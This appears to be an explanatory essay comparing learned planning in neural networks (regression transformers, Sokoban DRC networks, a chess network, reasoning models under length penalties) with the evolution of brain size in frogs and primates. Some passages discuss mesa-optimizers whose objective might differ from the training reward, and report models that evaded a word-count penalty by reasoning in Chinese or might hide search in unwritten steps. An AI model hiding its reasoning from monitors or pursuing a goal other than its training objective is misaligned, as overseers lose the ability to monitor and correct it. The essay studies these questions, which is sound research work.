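If von Oswald and colleagues are right that some transformers reduce an error step by step, those transformers would be mesa-optimizers in the strict sense, and their mesa-objective would be a small error on the examples in the input. This objective is very different from the ones that worry safety researchers, because it applies only to the numbers in one input and closely resembles the objective that the network was trained on.

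The training doesn't reward the network for pursuing anything else. In the regression experiments, the network's predictions don't affect later inputs or outputs, so it can't lower its loss by influencing them. Lange and Sprekeler's agents, by contrast, chose which arm to pull and so affected their own rewards.

Given a task with w = 2, a network that has memorized its training tasks confidently makes predictions for w = 1. A false assumption about which tasks exist is enough to explain this mistake. More examples don't correct it, because the network considers only values of w from its training. The mistake resembles that of the maze network with blue doors and red furniture, which navigates competently to the wrong place. An observer who saw only the errors could not tell whether the network had a false assumption or a different goal.

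Language may differ from regression. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that has to predict people might need to reproduce something like human judgement, including motives for preferring one choice over another, and could then reuse that machinery for its own optimization. A language model learns largely from text by people with goals, so a goal-directed process could in principle be useful even if the model is trained only to predict. Regression experiments can't test this, because the process that generates their numbers has no motives to reproduce.

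## A Sokoban-playing network that plans

Unlike the regression tasks, the puzzle game Sokoban gives a network something to plan. The player walks around a small grid and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban meets the condition that made planning worthwhile for the simulated prey, because a level offers many routes and nothing moves until the player does.

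### Planning judged by behaviour

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving them a model to predict the effects of their moves. The best design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. Later researchers studied DRC(3,3), which has three layers that each store 32 numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of nearby squares and a summary of the whole board, with the same weights for every square. The network goes through all three layers three times before each move.

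Some of the competing networks had a planning procedure built into their design. After a billion training steps, the researchers tested them all on levels they had not trained on:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves with a learned model | 84% |
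| LSTM, whose memory is not laid out like the board | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Looks ahead along a tree of moves | 57% |
| VIN | Imitates a standard planning algorithm | 56% |

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute.

They trained DRC networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000 training levels, the success rate of DRC(3,3) was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on those it trained on. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. In the regression experiments, larger transformers tended to memorize more, but here the larger network generalized better. DRC(1,1) may have done too little computation per move to work out long solutions, and so relied more on stored ones.

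Networks trained on only 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of those levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large pool provides a natural curriculum, in which easier levels prepare the network for harder ones. Variety may therefore have made the skill easier to learn, as it did in Kwon and colleagues' simplified network.

To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The network received no new information during the wait, but its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. The LSTM without a board-shaped memory did not improve.

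A large set of well-trained reactions might also have produced these results, so later researchers looked inside the network.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC(3,3) network for 250 million steps. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

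They began with probes, which are very simple models trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. One set predicted, for each square, whether the player would step onto it later in the level and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. Each prediction had five possible values, the four directions and "never". A probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself. Probes given the board instead of the network's memory did far worse, so the information about future moves must have come from the network.

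The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the network made 15 extra passes through its layers, and the probes' predictions of the player's later moves became more accurate over those passes.

The network sometimes changed its route in ways that suggest it was evaluating its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, but the box would have blocked the corridor, and the player could not have got behind it to push it the rest of the way. A few passes later, the network had switched to a longer route that worked. In other levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the planned route partway through, or removed one to open a shortcut, and the network revised its plan. Such layout changes separate planning from habit, although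 they present these cases as chosen examples and not as success rates.

### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network stores but never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the network's plans to show that it used them.

A probe's score for answer k on a square is wₖ · g, where g is the square's 32 numbers and wₖ is the probe's 32 weights for that answer. Adding wₖ to g raises the score by wₖ · wₖ, which is always positive, so the edit pushes the memory towards an answer such as "a box will leave this square to the right". The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and the appropriate direction onto the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights. They tested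 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Edited plan | Weights used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results from the random edits had standard deviations of up to 38 points, so the result for boxes in layer 1 is the least convincing. The other results are hard to explain unless the stored routes guide the network's moves.

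Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The plans and the benefit from time to think appeared together during training. The more accurately probes could read future moves from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when it had time to think.

### A separately trained network

For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both studies, so they are only partly independent, but this one used harder levels and a more precise way of editing plans. Its probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits to the box plan changed the box's direction as intended 49% of the time, or 82.5% when the researchers counted any of the three alternative directions that did not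 obviously ruin the level.

Edits to the player's route worked only about 21% of the time even on that generous count, far less often than in Bush and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that the player's planned route matters only when the player isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels for this test, the player had to walk to a distant group of boxes, whereas in the harder levels it spends much of the time pushing.

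The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when its plan was worse than usual, and the plan improved faster during circles than at other times. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of early circles. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still replaced many of their circling steps with waiting. Training had apparently led the network to give up some reward for time to compute.

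Most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. The benefit later plateaued on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network planned less, because a network that already takes enough time to plan gains little from extra time.

### How the network builds a route

Bush and colleagues thought the network's method resembled parallel bidirectional search, which extends several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) confirmed much of this by examining the weights.

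The researchers could read the network's plans without probes because particular numbers in each square's memory stand for particular directions. A high value for "right" means a box on that square will move right. The network first marks squares next to boxes and targets. Its weights then copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, or less strongly around a corner. The weights therefore contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after a push, although nobody trained the network to predict this.

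Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When there are two routes for the same box, each weakens the other until only one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were present at first, and the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

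Of the 96 sets of numbers in the network's memory, the researchers identified 59 that carried planned routes. When they erased what these had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route-carrying sets still produced a drop of 41.3%, so the gap isn't only due to group size. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that started from different random weights.

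The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. The team found no plans that existed side by side and no values for comparing them, so they concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in this sense. The competing routes are plans that exist side by side, but it is less clear whether a route's strength is an evaluation of its outcome.

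### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have also found signs of planning in a chess-playing network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the program's hand-built search. The network is a transformer that handles each square of the board much as a language model handles a word.

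In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing the network's activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice, and some attention heads carried information between those squares and the squares of earlier moves. The researchers had selected positions where look-ahead was especially likely, so the results show that the network can look ahead but don't show how often it does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly with the position.

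Even when the network looks ahead, its final move may not reflect that. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles it calls "forgotten" to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but doesn't determine the move. It concludes that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead. A player that makes a thoughtless move may therefore still have a working planner inside it. This is also a reason not to rely on behaviour alone when judging whether animals plan.

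### How much the design helped

Evolution shows that a blind process can produce a planner, and the Sokoban networks show that gradient descent can do so too, at least on many branching puzzles that share one set of rules. They also suggest how training avoided getting stuck at a half-built planner, since planning only two squares ahead already helps in an easy level and each additional square helps in slightly harder ones. DRC(1,1), whose plans were reliable only over short distances, still played fairly well.

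The DRC's design made learning to plan much easier, however. In Sokoban, a push affects only neighbouring squares, and the DRC has a place in memory for each square, local connections between these places, and repeated passes through the same weights. This structure is well suited to extending routes square by square. Gradient descent produced the procedure for doing so, but the designers had already provided the structure, much as some birds already had large brains when they reached variable habitats.

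Memory between moves seems less important than the network's layout. Both teams also found plans inside a ResNet, which has no memory and must compute its whole plan afresh before each move. Its plans improved from layer to layer, though it solved fewer levels than the DRC. The chess transformer processes the board square by square, but its connections aren't restricted to neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

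### Whether the network has its own objective

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues go further and call their network an agentic mesa-optimizer, meaning one that acts in an environment, and present it as proof that such systems exist. They argue that it plans, and that the strength of its routes works like an estimate of how good each move is. This estimate differs from the training reward, which falls by 0.1 with every step. Longer routes should therefore be weaker, but route strength doesn't depend on length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

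The planning claim is well supported, but the claim about an objective depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". A programmer can replace the scoring rule in a traditional chess program, and the program will plan for the new one. Nobody has identified such a replaceable part in the Sokoban network. Its tendency to put boxes on targets comes from where routes begin, and its preference for short routes comes from how fast they grow. The same numbers represent both what the network will do and how strongly it favours doing it. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward, but the training algorithm uses it to judge moves, and the network doesn't use it to choose them.

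The difference from the training reward is also harmless, as Taufeeque and colleagues say, because it concerns how the network avoids long routes, not what it is trying to achieve. Sokoban is a poor place to look for a more worrying difference, because pushing boxes onto targets earned the reward in every training level. An equivalent of the blue doors and red furniture would need levels in which two possible goals call for different moves. Researchers would also need to rule out failures of competence. In one level, the 2024 network kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target, which looks like a planning mistake rather than a different goal.

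### Varying the levels and looking for plans

Guez and colleagues varied the number of training levels but judged planning only by behaviour. Bush and colleagues and both of Taufeeque's teams looked inside networks, but only ones trained on the full set of 900,000 levels. These studies therefore don't show how many levels a network needs before it starts to plan, or whether it starts abruptly, as the toy model with a start-up cost predicts. Bush and colleagues list the influence of design and environment as a question for future work.

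The obvious experiment would be to train the same design on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels and examine each network in the same way. Probes alone would not be enough, because a network that had memorized the solution to a familiar level could also store its next 50 moves, and a probe would detect them just as easily. The researchers would have to use new levels, edit part of the network's plan or add a wall, and check whether the network worked out the rest of the route. They would also need to compare networks that solve similar shares of their training levels, since those trained on 1,000 may fail to plan only because they never learned to play well.

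## The energy cost of brains and compute penalties in training

The Sokoban network lost some reward by walking in circles while it improved its plan. Animals also lose time when they stop to think, but their brains use energy even when they aren't thinking about anything. Seasonal change can therefore favor larger or smaller brains. The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts larger brains in seasonal places, but the expensive brain hypothesis predicts smaller ones because winter leaves less energy to support a brain.

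### Frogs and long winters

Frogs and toads fit the second prediction. They stop moving when the temperature falls too low, and live on stored fat until it rises. In *How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions* (2023), Liao, Jiang and colleagues measured the temperature at which each of 116 species becomes inactive. They used temperature records to estimate how long each species is inactive every year. The estimates ranged from less than a day to about 250 days.

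Frog species with longer inactive periods had smaller brains for their body length. The partial correlation was −0.31 after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry, so inactivity accounted for about 10% of the remaining variation. The pattern also held among the 91 species that almost certainly have a long inactive period, so it doesn't depend only on the difference between frogs that have a winter and frogs that don't. Species with long winters also had more fat and larger testes, which suggests that energy went to those tissues instead. The estimate for each species is rough because the researchers measured only three or four males of each.

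Northern birds and frogs may differ because a resident bird has to find food all winter, while an inactive frog can't benefit from clever foraging but still uses energy on its brain. The brain also takes up a larger share of a frog's energy budget than of a bird's. Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, note that a gram of brain uses about as much energy in cold-blooded animals as in warm-blooded ones, although their bodies as a whole use less than a tenth as much.

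The evidence that food shortage itself shrinks brains is weaker. Among Luo and colleagues' 30 species, brains were smaller where temperature varied more (p = 0.048), but brain size had no clear relationship with variation in rainfall or the length of the dry season. In *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?*, Song, Griesser and colleagues (2023) found no effect of seasonal food supply on brain size across 350 species. They say they could have missed a real effect, since they estimated food supply from satellite measurements of how green the landscape was. Cold weather also lowers these animals' energy needs, so their food supply and their need for food may fall together.

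### Three costs and their counterparts

The frogs' brains need energy to run, but a brain also needs energy to grow and information to specify it. Each of these three requirements has a different counterpart in training.

| Cost in animals | Counterpart in training | When gradient descent responds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to run a brain | Computation each time the network runs | Only if the loss or reward takes time into account |
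| Energy to grow a brain | Computation used during training | Not directly, because the developers bear this cost |
| Information to specify a brain | Number of weights, or their size under weight decay | Weight decay affects every update, but developers usually fix the number of weights in advance |

Natural selection acts automatically on the energy a brain uses, because an animal that starves or raises fewer young leaves fewer descendants. According to Song and colleagues, the young of large-brained species can't supply enough energy for their growing brains on their own, and in birds, brain size has evolved together with the amount of food that parents provide. Training a large network also takes a lot of energy, but the loss doesn't include it, so gradient descent won't make the network smaller. Developers may respond to the electricity bill by building a smaller one.

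The information stored in a network's weights is the easiest resource to penalize in training, for instance through the weight decay that made transformers generalize from a smaller pool of tasks. The closest biological counterpart to this information is the size of the genome.

The comparison between brains and trained networks is weakest on the energy and computation they use. A standard network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of arithmetic for every input. The chess transformer uses as much computation when it follows a learned preference as when it looks ahead, so ordinary training applies no compute penalty to looking ahead.

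A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation, because it has to produce its answer by the last layer. Hubinger and colleagues regard this limit as an implicit time penalty, which is weaker for networks with memory. But a limit alone gives a network no reason to use less computation than it allows, whereas with a penalty on each step, the network does better to stop once another step would gain less than the penalty.

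Brains may be more like fixed-depth networks than they seem. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes a disagreement among biologists about whether hard thinking uses much more energy than idling. Some point out that blood glucose stays stable during mental tasks. Others cite animal experiments in which such tasks depleted glucose in particular brain regions, and human brain scans that show more activity there. If the extra energy is small, a brain's energy use depends mainly on its size, and each thought mainly takes time rather than extra energy.

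### Adding a price to the toy model

Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a time penalty would make learned optimizers less likely. Their toy model has no such penalty, but adding one shows what to expect. Suppose, for illustration, that each bit of search at run time lowers the model's score by c bits. The best amount of search, x, is then the one that maximizes:

(P − f(x)) / N + (1 − c)x

With f(x) = x², as before, the best x is N(1 − c)/2 as long as the training budget allows it. As c rises, search gradually decreases, and it disappears when c reaches 1.

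With a fixed overhead of 10 bits, a searcher does better than a model without search only if N(1 − c) is greater than about 6.3. For ten instances, the best amount of search falls from 5 bits to about 3.2 as c rises from 0 to 0.37, then drops to zero. For 20 instances, some search remains optimal until c reaches about 0.68, and for 100 instances until about 0.94. A time penalty can therefore reduce search without eliminating it, and eliminating it takes a larger penalty when the tasks are more varied.

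### A network that chooses when to think

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a network that can act or plan at each step. It navigates a maze of 16 cells with a hidden goal, and the walls and goal change every episode. Each time it reaches the goal, it receives a reward and restarts from a random cell. An episode lasts 20 simulated seconds, and a move takes 400 milliseconds.

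Instead of moving, the network can perform a rollout, in which it imagines up to eight moves in a row. This takes 120 milliseconds. The network chooses the imagined moves in the same way as real ones and uses a learned model of the maze to predict where they lead. It then receives the sequence as input, along with a signal for whether the moves reached where it expects the goal to be. There is no direct penalty for a rollout, but it leaves less time to move, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.3 of a move on average.

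After training on 8 million episodes, the network used rollouts on about 30% of its steps, which took up about 11% of its time. It used them most at the start of a trip and far from the goal, where 94 human players also took longest to decide. But how long people thought was only weakly correlated with how likely the network was to use a rollout. The correlation was 0.19, or 0.07 after controlling for distance to the goal.

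The rollouts improved the network's choices. Simulating a route that reached the goal made the network more likely to take that route's first step, and simulating one that failed made it less likely to. The network earned less reward when it could not use rollouts. It also earned less when the same number of rollouts happened at random times, so it had learned when a rollout was worth the delay.

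The amount of thinking depended on how good the network's immediate reactions were. Smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size used fewer as training progressed, relying more on immediate reactions. Hubinger and colleagues expected a time penalty to have this effect, since training gradually developed reactions that made some of the thinking unnecessary. But training covered only about 3% of the roughly 270 million possible mazes, so most mazes the network encountered were new to it, and it continued to plan.

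Jensen and colleagues built the rollout procedure into the network, so training had to teach it only when to use rollouts and how to respond to the results. The experiment shows that a network may keep using search when search takes time, but not whether gradient descent would have produced a search procedure under that condition.

### Length penalties on reasoning models

Language models can also vary how long they think. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and runs the whole network once for each token (a word or part of a word). Longer reasoning therefore takes more computation. Developers can put a price on it during reinforcement learning with a reward such as:

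reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports on a small model trained with a penalty of λ = 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, its average answer to a set of school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. This was an improvement by the formula, because the shorter answers reduced the average penalty by 0.245 per problem, while the lower accuracy reduced the average reward for correct answers by only 0.183. The accuracy loss therefore doesn't show that training went wrong. With this penalty, a token was worth writing only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least half a percentage point.

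Larger models that write long chains of thought have lost much less accuracy. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a penalty that adapts during training shortened one model's answers by 28% and a larger model's by 40%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step raises the probability of the correct answer, and mainly penalizes the steps that contribute little. Reasoning became 64.3% shorter on average, while accuracy rose by 5.7% compared with the original model.

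Shorter reasoning can improve accuracy because reasoning models often write more than they need. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On one set of competition maths problems, one model trained without a penalty wrote over 12,000 tokens per answer and got 19.5% right, while its best version with a penalty wrote about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. Another of the three models did at least as well without a penalty.

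The researchers asked each model the same questions many times to find out why longer reasoning could give worse results. As responses got longer, a model's most common answer was correct on more problems, but its individual attempts differed from that answer more often. Longer reasoning therefore still had a benefit, which scoring single attempts partly hides.

Researchers disagree about whether a length penalty has to reduce accuracy. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) says a loss of accuracy is inevitable and reports that stronger penalties shorten answers faster but give a worse trade-off between length and accuracy. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the loss to poor training methods and claims to have cut length by over 70% with better accuracy than earlier approaches. The disagreement may partly depend on where a model starts. In the *Implicit Compression Regularization*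 experiments, shorter answers were more often correct early in training, but this advantage shrank as the penalty continued, as one would expect if a penalty removes useless steps first and useful ones later.

Average accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on some problems. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) tests a penalty that begins only after a set number of tokens, called the budget. In a model with about 4 billion weights, a budget of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points on problems that had previously taken fewer than 512 tokens, but lowered it by 5.9 points on problems that had taken 2,048 to 4,095. But without any penalty, about a third of the model's attempts failed to finish within 4,096 tokens.

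### Less search or no search

Shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily contain less search, since a model could drop repetition and still try as many approaches. *ExpThink* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to compress reasoning, comes closer to measuring search by counting words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "backtrack". The count of these words fell by 78.8%, while the number of reasoning steps fell from 218.3 to 80.6 and accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Each remaining step contained about 43% fewer of these words, so the model seems to have cut back on doubt and second attempts in particular.

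About a fifth of these words still remained, and the reduction was smaller on competition problems that need long derivations. The count is also a rough measure, because "but" and "however" often have nothing to do with trying another approach, and a model can compare options without using any of the listed words.

Together with Jensen and colleagues' results, this supports a weaker version of the 2019 prediction. Penalizing time reduces search, especially where a prepared reaction would do nearly as well, but in none of these experiments did a penalty eliminate it. Hubinger and colleagues also conjectured, more speculatively, that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, but ordinary length penalties don't come close to selecting for the smallest circuit.

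The prediction also covered which systems training produces in the first place, and length penalties on reasoning models are usually applied too late to test that. The *Correct, Concise and Complete* experiments, for example, shortened the reasoning of models that could already reason at length, and did not include the penalty in the initial reinforcement learning. The Sokoban networks are closer to a test, because they learned to plan even though every move reduced their reward. But only the moves were penalized, not the passes through the layers before each move.

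A penalty also affects only what it measures. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models penalized for their word count learned to reason in Chinese. They may have done just as much computation as before, but to a developer who looked only at the word count, they would seem to have learned to think less.

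Models can also search without writing out their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason through hidden internal states instead of text. In 32% of multiple-choice questions, a model settled on one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. It was 34% more accurate on these questions than on the others. In 72% of the switches, the first answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was correcting a superficial first guess.

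The higher accuracy doesn't prove that switching helped, since the model may switch more often on questions it can solve, and only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer. Changing an answer also doesn't prove that the model searches using an internal objective. A penalty on written tokens would not have applied to any of these steps, so a model under such a penalty might move some of its search into unwritten steps. These experiments don't test whether that happens.

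## Ecological and social explanations of large brains

The resources a brain needs explain why some animals have small ones, but not what a large one is good for. Researchers usually look to primates for an answer, because their brains are large for their bodies and vary widely in size. According to *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, a mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, a chimpanzee's up to 450 grams and a human's 1,300 to 1,400 grams.

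According to ecological hypotheses, brains grew because finding and extracting food is difficult. A monkey that eats fruit has to remember which trees are about to ripen and how to get through a tough skin, while one that eats leaves has food all around it. According to social hypotheses, brains grew because living in a group is difficult. A monkey has to keep track of who outranks whom, who will take its side in a fight and who is trying to trick it.

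Some biologists think competition set off an arms race in intelligence. When monkeys get better at finding fruit, trees don't get much better at hiding it, but rivals can become cleverer too. If these biologists are right, training networks on varied solitary tasks may leave out the evolutionary pressure that mattered most.

### The primate evidence

In 1992, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared the neocortex ratios of 38 primate genera (groups of closely related species). This ratio is the size of the neocortex, a region involved in memory and learning, divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Primates with a higher ratio lived in larger groups, but the ratio had no clear relationship with the share of fruit in their diet. This finding became the main evidence for the social brain hypothesis, the idea that large brains evolved to manage complex social lives.

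Group size is only a rough measure of social complexity, and other measures have given contradictory results. In 2006, Schillaci reported that monogamous species had the largest brains, but a year later Shultz and Dunbar reported that species in which both sexes have several mates did. All three researchers claimed that their results supported the social brain hypothesis.

The contradiction led DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, to repeat the comparison with more than 140 species. They found that diet explained differences in brain size, but mating system and group size did not. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, fruit-eaters had 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters (KPBS, 2017).

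Fruit is scattered and seasonal, so finding it may require a better memory. But it also contains more energy than leaves, so it may simply supply the energy a large brain needs. *Whatever you want*, a paper on inconsistent results in this field, lists the further possibility that brains grew for some other reason and then required a richer diet.

Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, tested how much such findings depend on the behavioural data used. They kept the brain measurements the same but took behavioural data from two overlapping compilations, each covering roughly 100 species. They tested group size, diet, home range (the area an animal uses), whether the species is active by day, and whether it lives on the ground.

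| Species analysed | Factors linked to brain size, first compilation | Factors linked to brain size, second compilation |
|---|---|---|
| All available | Home range, daytime activity | Home range |
| The same species in both | Diet | Home range |
| Different species in each | Diet | None |
| Only species in an older set of brain measurements | Group size and diet, in the best-fitting model | Group size and diet, in the best-fitting model |

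Group size mattered only in the last row, which uses the older set of species that had supplied most of the support for the social brain hypothesis. Home range was the most consistent factor, but Powell and colleagues don't conclude that it drove brain growth, because they couldn't cleanly separate it from diet and daytime activity. Behaviour is also hard to summarize in one number per species, since estimates for different baboon populations vary about 20-fold for group size and about 100-fold for home range.

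Body size alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in the first compilation and 73% in the second. Adding all five factors raised these figures to only 80% and 75%.

The results also depend on the statistical method. The usual correction for shared ancestry assumes that a species adapts instantly when its way of life changes. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used a method that lets adaptation take time, and found a role for both explanations. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation that remained after allowing for body size. A change from a mostly solitary life to groups in which both sexes have several mates predicted brains about three times as large, though only for a lineage that had lived that way for the whole 73 million years of the family tree. Doubling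 group size, however, predicted brains 2.7% smaller.

Their result for diet also differs from that of DeCasien and colleagues. Brains seem to have shrunk in leaf-eaters instead of growing in fruit-eaters, perhaps because leaf-eaters need large guts. Grouse, which eat needles and buds, fit the same explanation.

Part of the dispute may come from what each side measures. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) pooled 44 earlier analyses and linked social behaviour to absolute brain size and the neocortex, and diet to brain size relative to the body. They had to combine p-values because many papers didn't report enough to calculate effect sizes, so the pooling shows which links recur but not how strong they are. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) combines the explanations,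 arguing that brains grew in species that relied on large groups for protection from predators, but could grow much only in those that also ate more fruit.

Other mammals may differ from primates. *Why big brains?* reports evidence for both explanations in primates, but only for ecological ones in carnivores.

### A model of how human brains grew

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, as *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* acknowledges. Large groups might favour large brains, or large brains might make large groups possible. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to identify causes by simulating the evolution of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives).

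Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which help her obtain more energy. This division at each age evolves over generations. She faces four types of challenge, and the researchers tried every mix of them to see which produced adults with the brains and bodies of real hominins.

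| Type of challenge | Example | Share in the best match to modern humans | Effect of a larger share on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | 60% | Larger |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting a rival | About 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how learning pays off |
| Competition between groups | Two partners outwitting two others | 10% | Usually smaller |

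These percentages are the shares of each type of challenge that a female faces, not each type's contribution to human brain growth. Cooperative challenges make up 30% of the mix but reduce brain size, because a female who can rely on her partner's skills gains less from putting energy into growing her own brain. The best match for Neanderthals, whose brains were larger than ours, is a mix of 80% ecological and 20% cooperative challenges.

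Competition set off arms races in some versions of the model, but these didn't produce lasting human-sized brains. As rivals became cleverer, energy became so hard to obtain that growing a large brain or body was no longer advantageous, and females reproduced early instead. In other versions, competition between individuals produced large brains in bodies that were too small.

Ecological challenges were not sufficient either. Human-sized brains evolved only if a female kept getting substantially more energy from extra skill as she learned. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have made this possible, because a young person who can learn from other people's discoveries doesn't run out of useful things to learn. The model doesn't simulate culture, so this is an interpretation.

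The model predicts a brain of 1.28 kilograms for modern humans, close to the observed 1.31. But the researchers chose the mix of challenges because it gave this match, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, know of no data on how ancient hominins divided their time. They also report that twelve of the model's 26 parameters come from measurements and that seven were adjusted by hand until the simulated females grew roughly as real ones do.

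The model's social challenges are also very simple. The outcome of a contest depends on the skill levels of the females involved, and the model leaves out bluffing, remembering betrayals and changing sides. It counts against the idea that competition alone drives brains to human size, but it doesn't test the richer social life Dunbar has in mind.

### Brain growth without direct selection

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) follows the same model through evolutionary time. In the run that ends with modern humans, the adult brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, although nothing in the model selects directly for a large brain. The number of offspring depends only on how many mature ovarian follicles a female has, and every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next.

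If a mutation makes a girl put more energy into her brain, she learns more, obtains more energy as an adult and has more follicles later in life, so the mutation spreads. Brain size and late fertility are therefore genetically correlated, and selection for fertility enlarges the brain. Without that correlation, brain size doesn't evolve in the model.

In González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's model, a large brain is useful because a female's skills depend on it. They call it a by-product only in the sense that two females with equal fertility have equal success, whatever their brains are like. This follows from the assumptions that brains don't affect survival and that fertility depends only on follicles. If large brains had also helped hominins survive, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts, selection would have favored them directly.

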